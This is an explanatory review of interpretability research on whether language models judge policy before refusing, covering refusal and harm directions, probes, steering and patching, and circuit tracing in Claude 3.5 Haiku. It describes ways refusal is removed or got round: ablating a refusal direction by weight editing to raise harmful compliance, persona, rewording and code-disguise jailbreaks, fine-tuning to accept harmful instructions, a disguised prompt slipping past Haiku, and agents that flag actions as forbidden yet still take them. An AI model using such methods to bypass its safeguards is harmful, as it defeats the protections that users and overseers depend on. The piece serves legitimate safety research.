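# Do language models check policy before they act? The evidence for an internal assess-then-act step

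## What an internal policy check would be and how to test for one

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies deploy them as assistants that answer questions and, increasingly, as agents that send emails, run code and operate other software. Developers train them to decline some requests, and the businesses that use them add their own rules in written instructions. A policy is any rule, from training or from the instructions, about what the model may do.

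In an assess-then-act sequence, a model first judges whether something is allowed, and that judgment then determines what it does. A refusal alone doesn't show that this happened, because training could also have produced a model that goes from request to refusal in one step, or one that forms a judgment that has no effect on its actions. The difference matters to a company that relies on its assistant to check itself. If the judgment controls the action, the company can monitor or improve the judgment and expect the behavior to follow. Otherwise, the assistant may register a violation and commit it anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes agents that label an action as one to block and still prefer it.

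Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computation produces its output. Researchers in this field try to tell these cases apart by reading and altering a model's internal activity.

### Three wirings for one refusal

A company gives its assistant a standing instruction never to send customer records outside the company. An employee asks it to email a spreadsheet of these records to a supplier, and the assistant declines. At least three internal mechanisms would produce this refusal.

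Only the *chain* wiring is an assess-then-act sequence. In it, the network combines the instruction with the request to produce the assessment "forbidden". That assessment then produces a refusal signal, internal activity that pushes the output toward declining.

In the *parallel* wiring, the network computes the same assessment and the same refusal signal, but it derives each separately from the words of the prompt, so the assessment plays no part in the refusal. The two nearly always agree because they depend on the same words. The network may still use the assessment elsewhere, for instance to word an explanation if the employee asks for one.

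In the *single-signal* wiring, one internal quantity rises when customer data and an outside address appear together, and that same quantity directly pushes the model toward declining, so there is no separate assessment to find.

### Just enough of a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens*, an introduction to these methods for non-experts (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits into four tokens. The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token position and adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

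Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons add to the vector at each token position. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, while multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

Within a run, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. An assessment that forms at the word "supplier" in layer 12 can affect a refusal signal at the end of the prompt in layer 15, but not the other way around.

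Researchers often find that a property, such as how harmful a request is or how French a text is, increases along a direction in the space of possible vectors. They also use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few parts from a dictionary of thousands. A part is called a feature if it responds to something a person can recognize.

### What each tool would find

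To illustrate how the wirings differ, suppose the assessment and the refusal signal each run from 0 to 10, and the assistant declines when the refusal signal is above 5. Both are 8 for the customer-records request, so the assistant declines. Both are 1 for a matched request, identical except that the attachment is a public price list, so the assistant sends the email. The single-signal wiring has only one number, which is 8 for the first request and 1 for the second.

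A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. They run a few hundred forbidden and permitted requests through the model, record the vectors, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe would do well under all three wirings, since each contains something that separates 8 from 1.

Steering changes a model's activity while it runs. Researchers replace the residual stream $x$ with $x + \alpha r$, where $r$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes $x$ in the opposite direction. Ablation removes a component or a direction. To ablate a direction $r$ of length one, researchers replace $x$ with $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, which removes the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ and leaves the rest.

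A swap test, also called patching or interchange, replaces one component's activity with what that component produced on a matched prompt. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". When they copied the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. A swap inserts a value that the network did produce, whereas steering can push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

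| What researchers do | Chain | Parallel | Single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for "forbidden" | 95% correct | 95% correct | 95% correct |
| Customer records: steer the assessment down by 7 | Assessment 1, refusal signal 1: sends | Assessment 1, refusal signal 8: declines | Signal 1: sends |
| Customer records: steer the refusal signal down by 7, then ask whether the rule forbids the email | Assessment 8, refusal signal 1: sends, answers "yes" | Assessment 8, refusal signal 1: sends, answers "yes" | Signal 1: sends, answers "no" |
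| Price list: swap in the assessment from the customer-records run | Assessment 8, refusal signal 8: declines | Assessment 8, refusal signal 1: sends | Signal 8: declines |

No single row of the table shows how the assessment and refusal are connected. Steering the assessment can reveal whether the two run in parallel, but it can't distinguish a chain, in which the assessment leads to refusal, from a single signal that serves as both. To distinguish those, researchers have to steer the refusal signal and check whether the judgment stays the same.

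Real networks will also mix the wirings. If the assessment supplied 2 of the refusal signal's 8 points and a parallel route supplied the other 6, removing the assessment would leave 6 points and the assistant would still decline. Good experiments therefore report how much the refusal signal changed as well as whether the reply flipped.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the main ways swap tests can mislead. Putting a value from the permitted run into the forbidden run tests whether the value it replaces was necessary for the refusal, and the reverse swap tests whether that value is sufficient to cause one. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the assistant declines if either the rule assessment or a general caution about outside addresses is high. When both are high, removing the assessment alone changes nothing, and a researcher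 who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the assessment had no role in refusals. Networks also contain backup components that take over when the usual ones are disabled. In one case the paper cites, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

An ordinary swap also cannot distinguish a component that acts *through* the assessment from one that acts directly on the refusal signal while the assessment only strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching can, because it changes only what one component passes to one chosen later component.

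Another limit is that a component's measured effect may not hold when other components change. Swapping a head might move the output by half a point on its own, but by a different amount once an earlier head has changed too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested pairs of components in three models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted between the two was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they swapped both at once. The interaction is sometimes small. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

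### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Researchers train the probe, a classifier that the network itself does not use. The residual stream carries many kinds of information, including the language, tone and subject of the request, and the probe can detect any of this information whether or not a later layer uses it.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give a clear example from outside safety. They studied the realization effect, a finding in behavioral economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a settled one. They asked whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, represents the difference between paper and settled outcomes, and whether its choices depend on that representation. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they averaged the layer-18 activity for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other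 to get a direction.

On new material, the direction correctly ordered the two prompts in 91% of 756 validation pairs and 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a risky choice. On two small sets that another model wrote, it correctly ordered 93% of 28 pairs and 75% of 12.

Then they steered along the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. At all five strengths, four toward "settled" and one toward "paper", the median change in both choices was zero. The average wager rose slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, but it rose whichever way they steered, including by about 12 francs toward "paper". If the direction controlled the wager, steering toward "paper" would have lowered it. Without steering, a larger difference along the direction within matched pairs was not associated with a larger difference in the wager (a correlation of 0.07) or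 in the risk level (0.001).

Walsh and Barkett note that the null result covers only one model, one layer and steering at the last token. When they asked the model to label each scenario as settled or paper, the same steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, in a diagnostic run with some faulty prompts. Steering along this direction may therefore have little effect even on the model's judgment, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about whether that judgment drives the wager. The experiment still shows that a direction can classify held-out prompts well even when steering along it doesn't change the behavior it ought to explain.

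Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same gap within a single probe. The probe reads whether a statement is true from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, labels statements true or false. They split the probe's direction into features and compared the 16 that mattered most to the probe with the 16 that mattered most to the model's answer. Only 2 features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers that process balanced brackets, where researchers can compute the relevant variables exactly. It reports that nesting depth remains readable in these models, although erasing it hardly affects their behavior.

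### Checks in writing and checks in silence

The tools so far search the model's vectors for a check that it doesn't write out. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text produced before the answer or action. The assistant in the example might write "the supplier is outside the company, so the rule applies" and then decline.

A written check is easier to study, because anyone can read it and researchers can edit it and let the model continue. Each written token also goes back into the model as input, so a written conclusion is available to every layer of every later step, whereas a silent check has to finish within the layers of the network. But the text may also record a decision that the network had already made, so the wiring question applies here too. The sentence about the supplier could cause the refusal, or both could follow from a silent assessment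 a moment earlier.

The two kinds of check can differ greatly in how much they affect an agent's actions. In a grid-world experiment, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing the reasoning text strongly changed which action an agent preferred. Editing a hidden representation that predicted the agent's decisiveness had much less effect.

### Four tests

A claim that a model checks policy before it acts, silently or in writing, should pass four tests.

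1. Separation: the assessment and the refusal signal are distinct, and there are cases, natural or induced, in which one is high and the other low.
2. Order: the assessment appears before the refusal signal, at a lower layer or an earlier token.
3. Control: changing the assessment changes the action.
4. Rule: the assessment responds to the rule in force and not only to the topic of the request.

If a single signal serves as both the policy assessment and the decision to act, the model fails the separation test. A model that computes the two in parallel fails the control test, because changing the assessment would not change the action. Order is the weakest of the four tests, since two parallel computations can easily finish at different layers without one affecting the other.

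The rule test guards against a different mistake, which is counting a fixed reaction to a topic as a policy check. An assistant might have an internal signal that detects customer data early and causes the refusal. This assistant would pass the tests for separation, order and control. But if the company changed its instruction to let approved suppliers receive customer records, the signal would fire as before, so the assistant has a chain wiring but no policy check.

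To test for this, researchers have to vary the rule and the case independently. The original rule bars customer records from leaving but allows price lists to leave, and a reversed rule does the opposite. They can pair each rule with each spreadsheet, so that every rule and every spreadsheet appears once with "allowed" and once with "forbidden", and neither alone determines the answer.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built 200 such sets of four from regulatory rules. They tested probes on a model's activity and guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen text. On ordinary compliance cases, their own probe scored 0.952 with the rule present and 0.955 with it deleted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every violation ranks above every compliant case. On the crossed sets, the guard models and existing probes fell to between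 0.50 and 0.54. Even a probe trained on the crossed cases reached only 0.67, and it classified all four cases in a set correctly 11% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. One guard model that takes the rule as input identified the governing clause in over 90% of cases, but changed its verdict in only 7% when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct.

An ordinary language model, asked for a verdict in a single token, also scored at chance. When the same model could reason step by step first, it scored 0.849 and got 74% of the sets entirely right, on a sample of 40. Sadhu and colleagues did not match the amount of computation, so this does not prove that the reasoning itself caused the improvement, but it is consistent with the idea that a model has difficulty applying an unfamiliar rule without writing out its reasoning. None of these results shows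 what triggers a model's own refusals, since a detector can miss a signal that the model uses. They do show how well a detector that tracks only topic can appear to track policy. Experiments that only compare harmful requests with harmless ones never change the rule, so they cannot show whether a signal passes the rule test.

### The single refusal direction

The best-known early result seemed to favor the single-signal wiring. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They measured at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's last word and the reply. This gave one candidate direction per layer and token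 position, and they kept the one that best turned refusal on and off.

Ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stop refusing. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Making the ablation permanent by editing the model's weights raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B fulfilled on a standard test from 7% to 79%. In most models, the edit barely changed general-knowledge and arithmetic scores.

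Finding one direction that switches refusal on and off does not show that refusal is a single signal with nothing behind it. Any of the three wirings would produce such a direction, provided the refusal signal passes through a narrow point on its way to the output. In the table of invented numbers, steering the refusal signal down makes the assistant send the email under every wiring. The method also could not separate harm from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

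Later work has found more than one direction that can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as *Minionese* (2026) recounts, found families of such directions, and the forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two nearly perpendicular ones for two categories of harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed clearly in geometry, but steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, so several directions can feed into what behaves like one control. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

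None of this shows whether an assessment feeds into that control. To test for one, researchers need a harm signal, meaning internal activity that tracks whether a request is harmful, and they must be able to change it independently of the refusal signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports finding such a signal.

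## Harm judgment and refusal as separate signals in chat models

Researchers can separate a chat model's harm judgment from its refusal by studying its mistakes, when it answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to look for a harm signal distinct from the refusal signal in three open chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.

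### Two positions in the prompt

The fixed formatting tokens around a user's message are called a template. Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction (the instruction token) and at the last token of the whole prompt (the final token), which comes a few template tokens later. The template is the same for every request, so the final token adds no information about what the user wants. If the network represents something at the final token that it did not represent at the instruction token, it computed that information between the two.

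They picked these positions after noticing that the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at the template tokens, after the network has processed the request.

Zhao and colleagues then sorted requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. None used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. The first two groups, in which the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. For each request in the other two groups, they measured at each layer which cluster it was closer to.

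At the instruction token, the requests that the model had handled wrongly were grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that it had answered lay near the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused lay near the answered harmless ones. At the final token, the mistakes were grouped by whether the model had answered or refused. The team also tested the other template tokens and the three tokens before them, but only the instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

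Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found a weakness in this comparison. To decide which requests counted as answered for the instruction token, Zhao and colleagues ran the models without the later template tokens. Mishra and colleagues repeated that run on 18 models and found that removing these tokens mostly made replies incoherent and did not increase compliance. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests that counted as answered grew from 39 to 226, while the share of those requests with a truly compliant reply fell from 88% to 10%. The model refuses most of the added requests under its normal template, so they resemble refused harmful requests, as would be expected. The result also weakens the original hint that refusal forms at the template tokens.

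The difference between the positions survives a better test, though. Mishra and colleagues kept the full template and compared 15 models on 1,048 prompts, using the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. They gave each prompt a score for how much closer its vector lay to the harmful average than to the harmless one. For a pair of models A and B, they kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that A's score is higher on a prompt that A refused than on one that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Their statistic is

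$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

If the scores only reflect how bad a prompt looks, both models rank the prompts identically and $\Pi$ is 0. This is because A refuses exactly the prompts that B answers in this set, so a shared ranking that is right 70% of the time for A is right 30% of the time for B. $\Pi$ rises above 0 only if each model's score follows that model's own refusals.

The median was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the final token. For comparison, a model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal phrase reached 0.45. One prompt that illustrates the difference asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, even though its score at the instruction token marked the prompt as harmful. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and its score marked it as harmful only at the final token.

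Mishra and colleagues also examined the final token layer by layer. In the first 40% of layers, the score was as unrelated to the model's own decision as it was at the instruction token. A relationship appeared 40% to 50% of the way through the layers and strengthened after that. This result passes the order test, but the test is easy to pass here. The network can't represent the complete request before the instruction token, and it must represent the coming reply by the top layer of the final token, which produces the reply's first word.

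### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues note that the clustering has another possible explanation. The final token may also represent harm, and the model may misjudge some requests there. A misjudged harmful request would then look like an answered harmless one because the model represented it as harmless. To rule this out, they needed to change each signal and observe the effect on the model's judgment.

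The harm direction was the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors at the instruction token, and the refusal direction was extracted at the final token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was around 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Adding either direction while the model processed a harmless request could make it refuse. Measuring refusals therefore couldn't distinguish the two directions, since the harm direction might just have been a second way of triggering refusal.

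In an ordinary chat, a strong harm signal and a strong refusal signal both lead to words of refusal. The reply inversion task separates them by making the answer that admits harm a word of agreement. The researchers rewrite the request as a statement of what the user wants, such as "User wants to make a cake", and ask the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A direction that raises the harm assessment should move the answer toward "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should move it toward "No".

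That is what Zhao and colleagues found. Their slides give these worked examples:

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

The harm direction is the more convincing half of the result because it produces refusals in ordinary chat and "Certainly" in the inverted task. It therefore can't just be promoting words of refusal or agreement, but a change in the harm assessment explains both responses. If a single signal served as both judgment and refusal, we also wouldn't expect it to produce opposite answers depending on where the researchers extracted it.

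The effect of refusal steering is harder to interpret. The model still answers "No" about the cake, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the steering leaves its judgment of harm unchanged. But a direction that promotes the word "No" would produce the same answer whatever the model's judgment was. The bomb example suggests that the refusal direction does this, because it changes a correct "Certainly" to "No". If that "No" reflected the model's judgment, steering toward refusal would have made the model judge bombs harmless.

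A reader of the team's online summary raised a related objection. The reader asked whether the figure's vertical axis, labeled "refusal rate", showed how often the model said "No". A model that answers "No" to a question has still answered it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produced "No", the reader argued, then it had failed to cause a real refusal, which might undermine the idea that this direction controls refusal.

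The authors confirmed that the figure showed the rate of "No" answers. They said that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that makes the model output words of refusal, and that whether these words amount to declining depends on the context. They hypothesized that fine-tuning teaches a model to use such words to refuse, and left open whether models represent declining to answer as a concept of its own. When the reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the authors said they expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

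The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the task can't measure the model's judgment while the refusal direction is active. Neutral answer labels such as "A" and "B" would help. So would removing the refusal direction and checking whether the judgment survives. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with moral judgments. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgment almost unchanged, at 0.73 against 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at about 0.75. Judgment and refusal therefore separate cleanly in Olmo but only partly in Llama.

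Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the harm half of the inversion task on newer models. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it first flipped 23%, but in a stricter run that matched steering strength and compared the harm direction with random ones, it flipped none and moved replies slightly toward "safe". So we can't yet expect the inversion result in every chat model.

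### When behavior changes and the harm signal stays

Jailbreaks can test whether harm judgment and refusal are separate without steering the model, because they change the model's behavior while the underlying request stays harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harm signal remained strong for some of them.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm and refusal signals respond differently to different kinds of jailbreak. In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, successful prompts that gave the model a persona kept the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. Successful prompts that reworded the request kept the refusal signal high and the harm signal low, and those that disguised it as code lowered both. The persona and reworded prompts are natural cases of one signal being high while the other is low, which the separation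 test requires. The reworded prompts are also hard to reconcile with any simple account of refusal, since the model complied while its refusal signal was active.

Later training can produce a similar split between harm judgment and refusal. Zhao and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions and found that the fine-tuning had minimal impact on the models' internal belief of harmfulness. By "belief" they mean only which cluster a request's vector falls closer to. Because this signal stayed stable, they used it to build a detector called Latent Guard.

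This shows that a harm signal isn't enough to guarantee refusal, but not what the fine-tuning changed. It could have cut the link from assessment to refusal if the two form a chain, or changed only the refusal branch if they run in parallel. According to the project page, the measured refusal signal also barely changed. If so, at least part of the change must lie downstream of that signal or on a route around it.

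### Masking the heads that produce refusal

The directions so far come from comparing prompts, so they can also pick up other differences between the prompts. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead tried to isolate harm recognition by switching refusal off inside the model. They used an existing search algorithm to find a small set of attention heads that refusal depends on in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then recorded activity for harmful and harmless prompts, with and without these heads masked.

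Write $h$ for normal activity and $m$ for masked activity. With the heads masked, the refusal signal should be gone, so what still separates harmful from harmless prompts should be recognition:

$$\text{recognition} \approx m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The effect of masking on a harmful prompt, $h_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmful}}$, contains the lost refusal signal, but also any side effects of disabling heads. Harmless prompts have the side effects without the refusal, so Wu and colleagues subtract one from the other:

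$$\text{execution} \approx (h_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmful}}) - (h_{\text{harmless}} - m_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Wu and colleagues train linear probes on these vectors and call the directions the probes learn the recognition axis and the execution axis. The cosine similarity between the two axes starts at about −0.9 in early layers and approaches that of random vector pairs in deep layers. They interpret this as a shift from reflex to independence. In their account, recognition and refusal are tied together in opposite directions in early layers, but in later layers the model can recognize harm without refusing.

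The early part of this pattern may come partly from the method. Rearranging the second formula gives

$$\text{execution} \approx (h_{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{harmless}}) - (m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}),$$

and the last bracket is the recognition axis with a minus sign. The similarity will therefore be negative wherever masking the heads widens the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along that axis, whether or not the model has a reflex. Chua and colleagues, who compared prompts without masking anything, found a different curve in Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity between their harm and refusal directions peaked around layer 12 and then fell through the late layers. The two studies agree only on the late layers, where the directions are close to perpendicular. Chua and colleagues found similar structure in five model families, and also in vectors from the first 32 tokens of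 the reply.

A harm signal could help cause refusal even if the harm and refusal directions are perpendicular, because an attention head can read one direction and write to another. The angle between them also depends on where researchers measure. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token. The similarity was 0.98 when both directions came from the instruction token and from overlapping sets of prompts.

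Wu and colleagues also tested the roles of the two axes by steering along each one. They wrote 100 prompts that could be read as either innocent or sinister, half story openings and half requests for instructions, then added the recognition axis and counted how many replies took the sinister reading. In a separate test, they added the execution axis to 100 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset.

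| Per 100 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinister readings, no steering | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Sinister readings, recognition axis added | 42 | 74 | 96 |
| Refusals among these | 4 | 69 | 90 |
| Everyday instructions refused, execution axis added | 96 | 42 | 18 |

Llama is the clearest case of recognition without refusal. Raising the recognition axis made its replies dark, turning a calm description of blue water into a scene with the smell of burning trash, but Llama usually added a warning and rarely refused. Raising the execution axis made it decline nearly everything. Mistral and Qwen mostly refused when the recognition axis was raised, and responded less to the execution axis.

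These results could reflect a chain from recognition to refusal in Mistral and Qwen, and a weaker connection in Llama. But because Wu and colleagues count a refusal as a sinister reading, an axis that triggered refusal directly, without changing the interpretation of the prompt, would produce much the same numbers for Mistral and Qwen. Distinguishing the two explanations in these models would require something like the reply inversion task. Wu and colleagues also found that strengthening the recognition axis never restored refusals while the refusal heads stayed masked. They treat this as evidence that recognition and refusal are independent, but the same result would be expected if recognition led to refusal through those heads.

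The execution axis also differs in the words it promotes. In the last layer, Llama's axis points toward "legal" and "I", and Mistral's toward "warning". Qwen's points mostly toward code fragments, with an occasional "NO". At least for Llama and Mistral, this fits the idea that part of what researchers call a refusal signal is a push toward particular words.

### One harm direction or several

Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varies with the category of risk, so treating it as a single direction is a simplification. The refusal direction is more consistent across categories.

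A later project followed these differences through training in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish snapshots from its first steps onward. The researchers extracted a direction for each of seven categories in 39 snapshots: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence. The seven directions never merged into one. Those for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed close together throughout, privacy was farther away, and hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Fine-tuning into an assistant moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the general harm direction, but they remained separate from it.

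Some of this structure comes from vocabulary. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even in early training snapshots, when the model had learned almost nothing. The untrained model dropped to near chance only when the researchers used test prompts that kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful content. Performance on these prompts then rose over training. The arrangement of the categories was also partly visible from the start.

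The refusal signal seems to form later in training. Reblitz-Richardson compared the direction that separates requests the finished Olmo 3 refuses from those it answers with its counterpart before any assistant training. Their similarity was only 0.155, which is above chance but far from a match. Directions for moral content had essentially settled by the end of pretraining, though assistant training then rotated them by about 40 degrees. Results from the other Olmo project are consistent with this. Its harm directions from late pretraining could steer the finished assistant's refusals a little, and those from after assistant training steered them much more strongly.

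If several related harm signals feed a shared refusal control, that would explain much of this and fit Joad and colleagues' finding that different refusal directions have much the same effect on behavior. Removing one harm direction might then leave others in place, so a test that removes only one may underestimate how much refusal depends on harm signals.

### How much of a refusal comes from the harm signal

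Steering gives the most direct evidence on whether the harm signal controls refusal. Without steering, the finished Olmo 3 model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and everyday questions. Steering its activations toward harm raised refusals sharply, sometimes to nearly every question, while steering them away from harm lowered refusals only modestly. So a strong harm signal can cause refusal, but weakening that signal usually doesn't prevent refusal. The remaining refusals could come from a parallel route, from backup components, or from harm directions that the steering missed.

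The finding that adding the harm direction causes refusals also needs some caution. Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions most alike in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so adding one there necessarily adds some of the other. The resulting refusal may not depend on any assessment of harm, which is less of a risk with swap tests.

Reblitz-Richardson ran such swaps on closely matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgments. In Olmo 3, copying activity from one request into its twin along a single harm direction changed the refusal signal 33% as much as an unrestricted copy did. The share was 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the layers and scaling differed, so the ranking of the models means little. The Olmo 3 result resembles the mixed wiring in the customer-records example, in which the assistant would still decline without the assessment.

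The models differ in what makes up the rest. When Reblitz-Richardson copied 16 directions that carry moral content in Olmo 3, this reproduced 24% of the change in the refusal signal, no better than copying the harm direction alone, but 66% of the change in the model's moral judgment. The gap between 24% and 66% is uncertain because the test used only 42 pairs. In Llama, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the change in the refusal signal. Olmo 3 seems to base refusal on something narrower than its moral judgment, while Llama seems to use much of the same information for both. These results measure changes in an internal signal, and Olmo 3 refuses so few of the test requests that the swaps provide little evidence about its actual replies.

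*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which harm judgment and refusal seem even less connected. Its harm signal is clearest at layer 9, while the activity that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, the effect on refusal words faded before the output.

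The evidence that the signals are separate is therefore good, but the evidence that one drives the other is partial and varies by model. No experiment changed the rule, so none of this evidence addresses the rule test. The harm signal may also reflect little more than the request's wording. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on the instruction token with 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, the probes ranked reworded prompts about as well as ordinary text classifiers without access to the model's activity.

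## How Claude 3.5 Haiku turns detected harm into a refusal or a wrong answer

Comparing average activity across prompts can reveal a harm signal and a refusal signal, but not much about what connects them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from October 2024. They built a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons out of 30 million features and used it to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of how features raise or lower one another's activity on a single prompt. Because the substitute copies the model imperfectly, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the model itself.

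### From a specific danger to a refusal

The main example of a refusal requires one step of inference. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it declines to write one for using both, which together give off a toxic gas. In the graph, the words "bleach" and "ammonia" activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate features for harmful requests, which in turn activate features for refusing. The refusal features promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's apologies. The danger features also feed into features for warning the user, which the refusal features normally suppress.

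The ablations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* fit this order. When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the features for refusing and warning became less active, and Haiku wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later, because the suppression didn't cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own reply. When they suppressed the harmful-request features and left the danger features alone, Haiku stopped refusing, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement. Suppressing the human-assistant conversation features made it open with a warning.

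This is better evidence for a chain than the direction studies provide. Removing the knowledge of danger also stops the refusal, but when only the refusal is removed, the knowledge remains and still shapes the text. However, the evidence comes from one prompt, and the researchers set the features to negative multiples of their usual values, which the network may never produce on its own.

Researchers looked for a general pattern by estimating connections between features that hold across prompts and drawing graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently mattered when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, and refusal features lie deeper in the network.

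The specific harm features respond mostly to text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones respond mostly to conversations in which someone asks an assistant for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features when they trained their feature dictionaries on pretraining text alone. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general category that triggers refusal, and the Olmo 3 results are consistent with this.

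The method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. These cases show that a chain from detected harm to refusal exists in Haiku, but not how many of its refusals depend on one.

### When the harm first appears in the reply

One prompt in the same study temporarily got past Haiku's refusal by disguising its dangerous topic, so that the model had to assemble the key word itself. The graph shows no sign that Haiku represented the whole word before writing it. Separate features each promoted a piece of the word, and the pieces combined only in the output. Haiku then began to answer.

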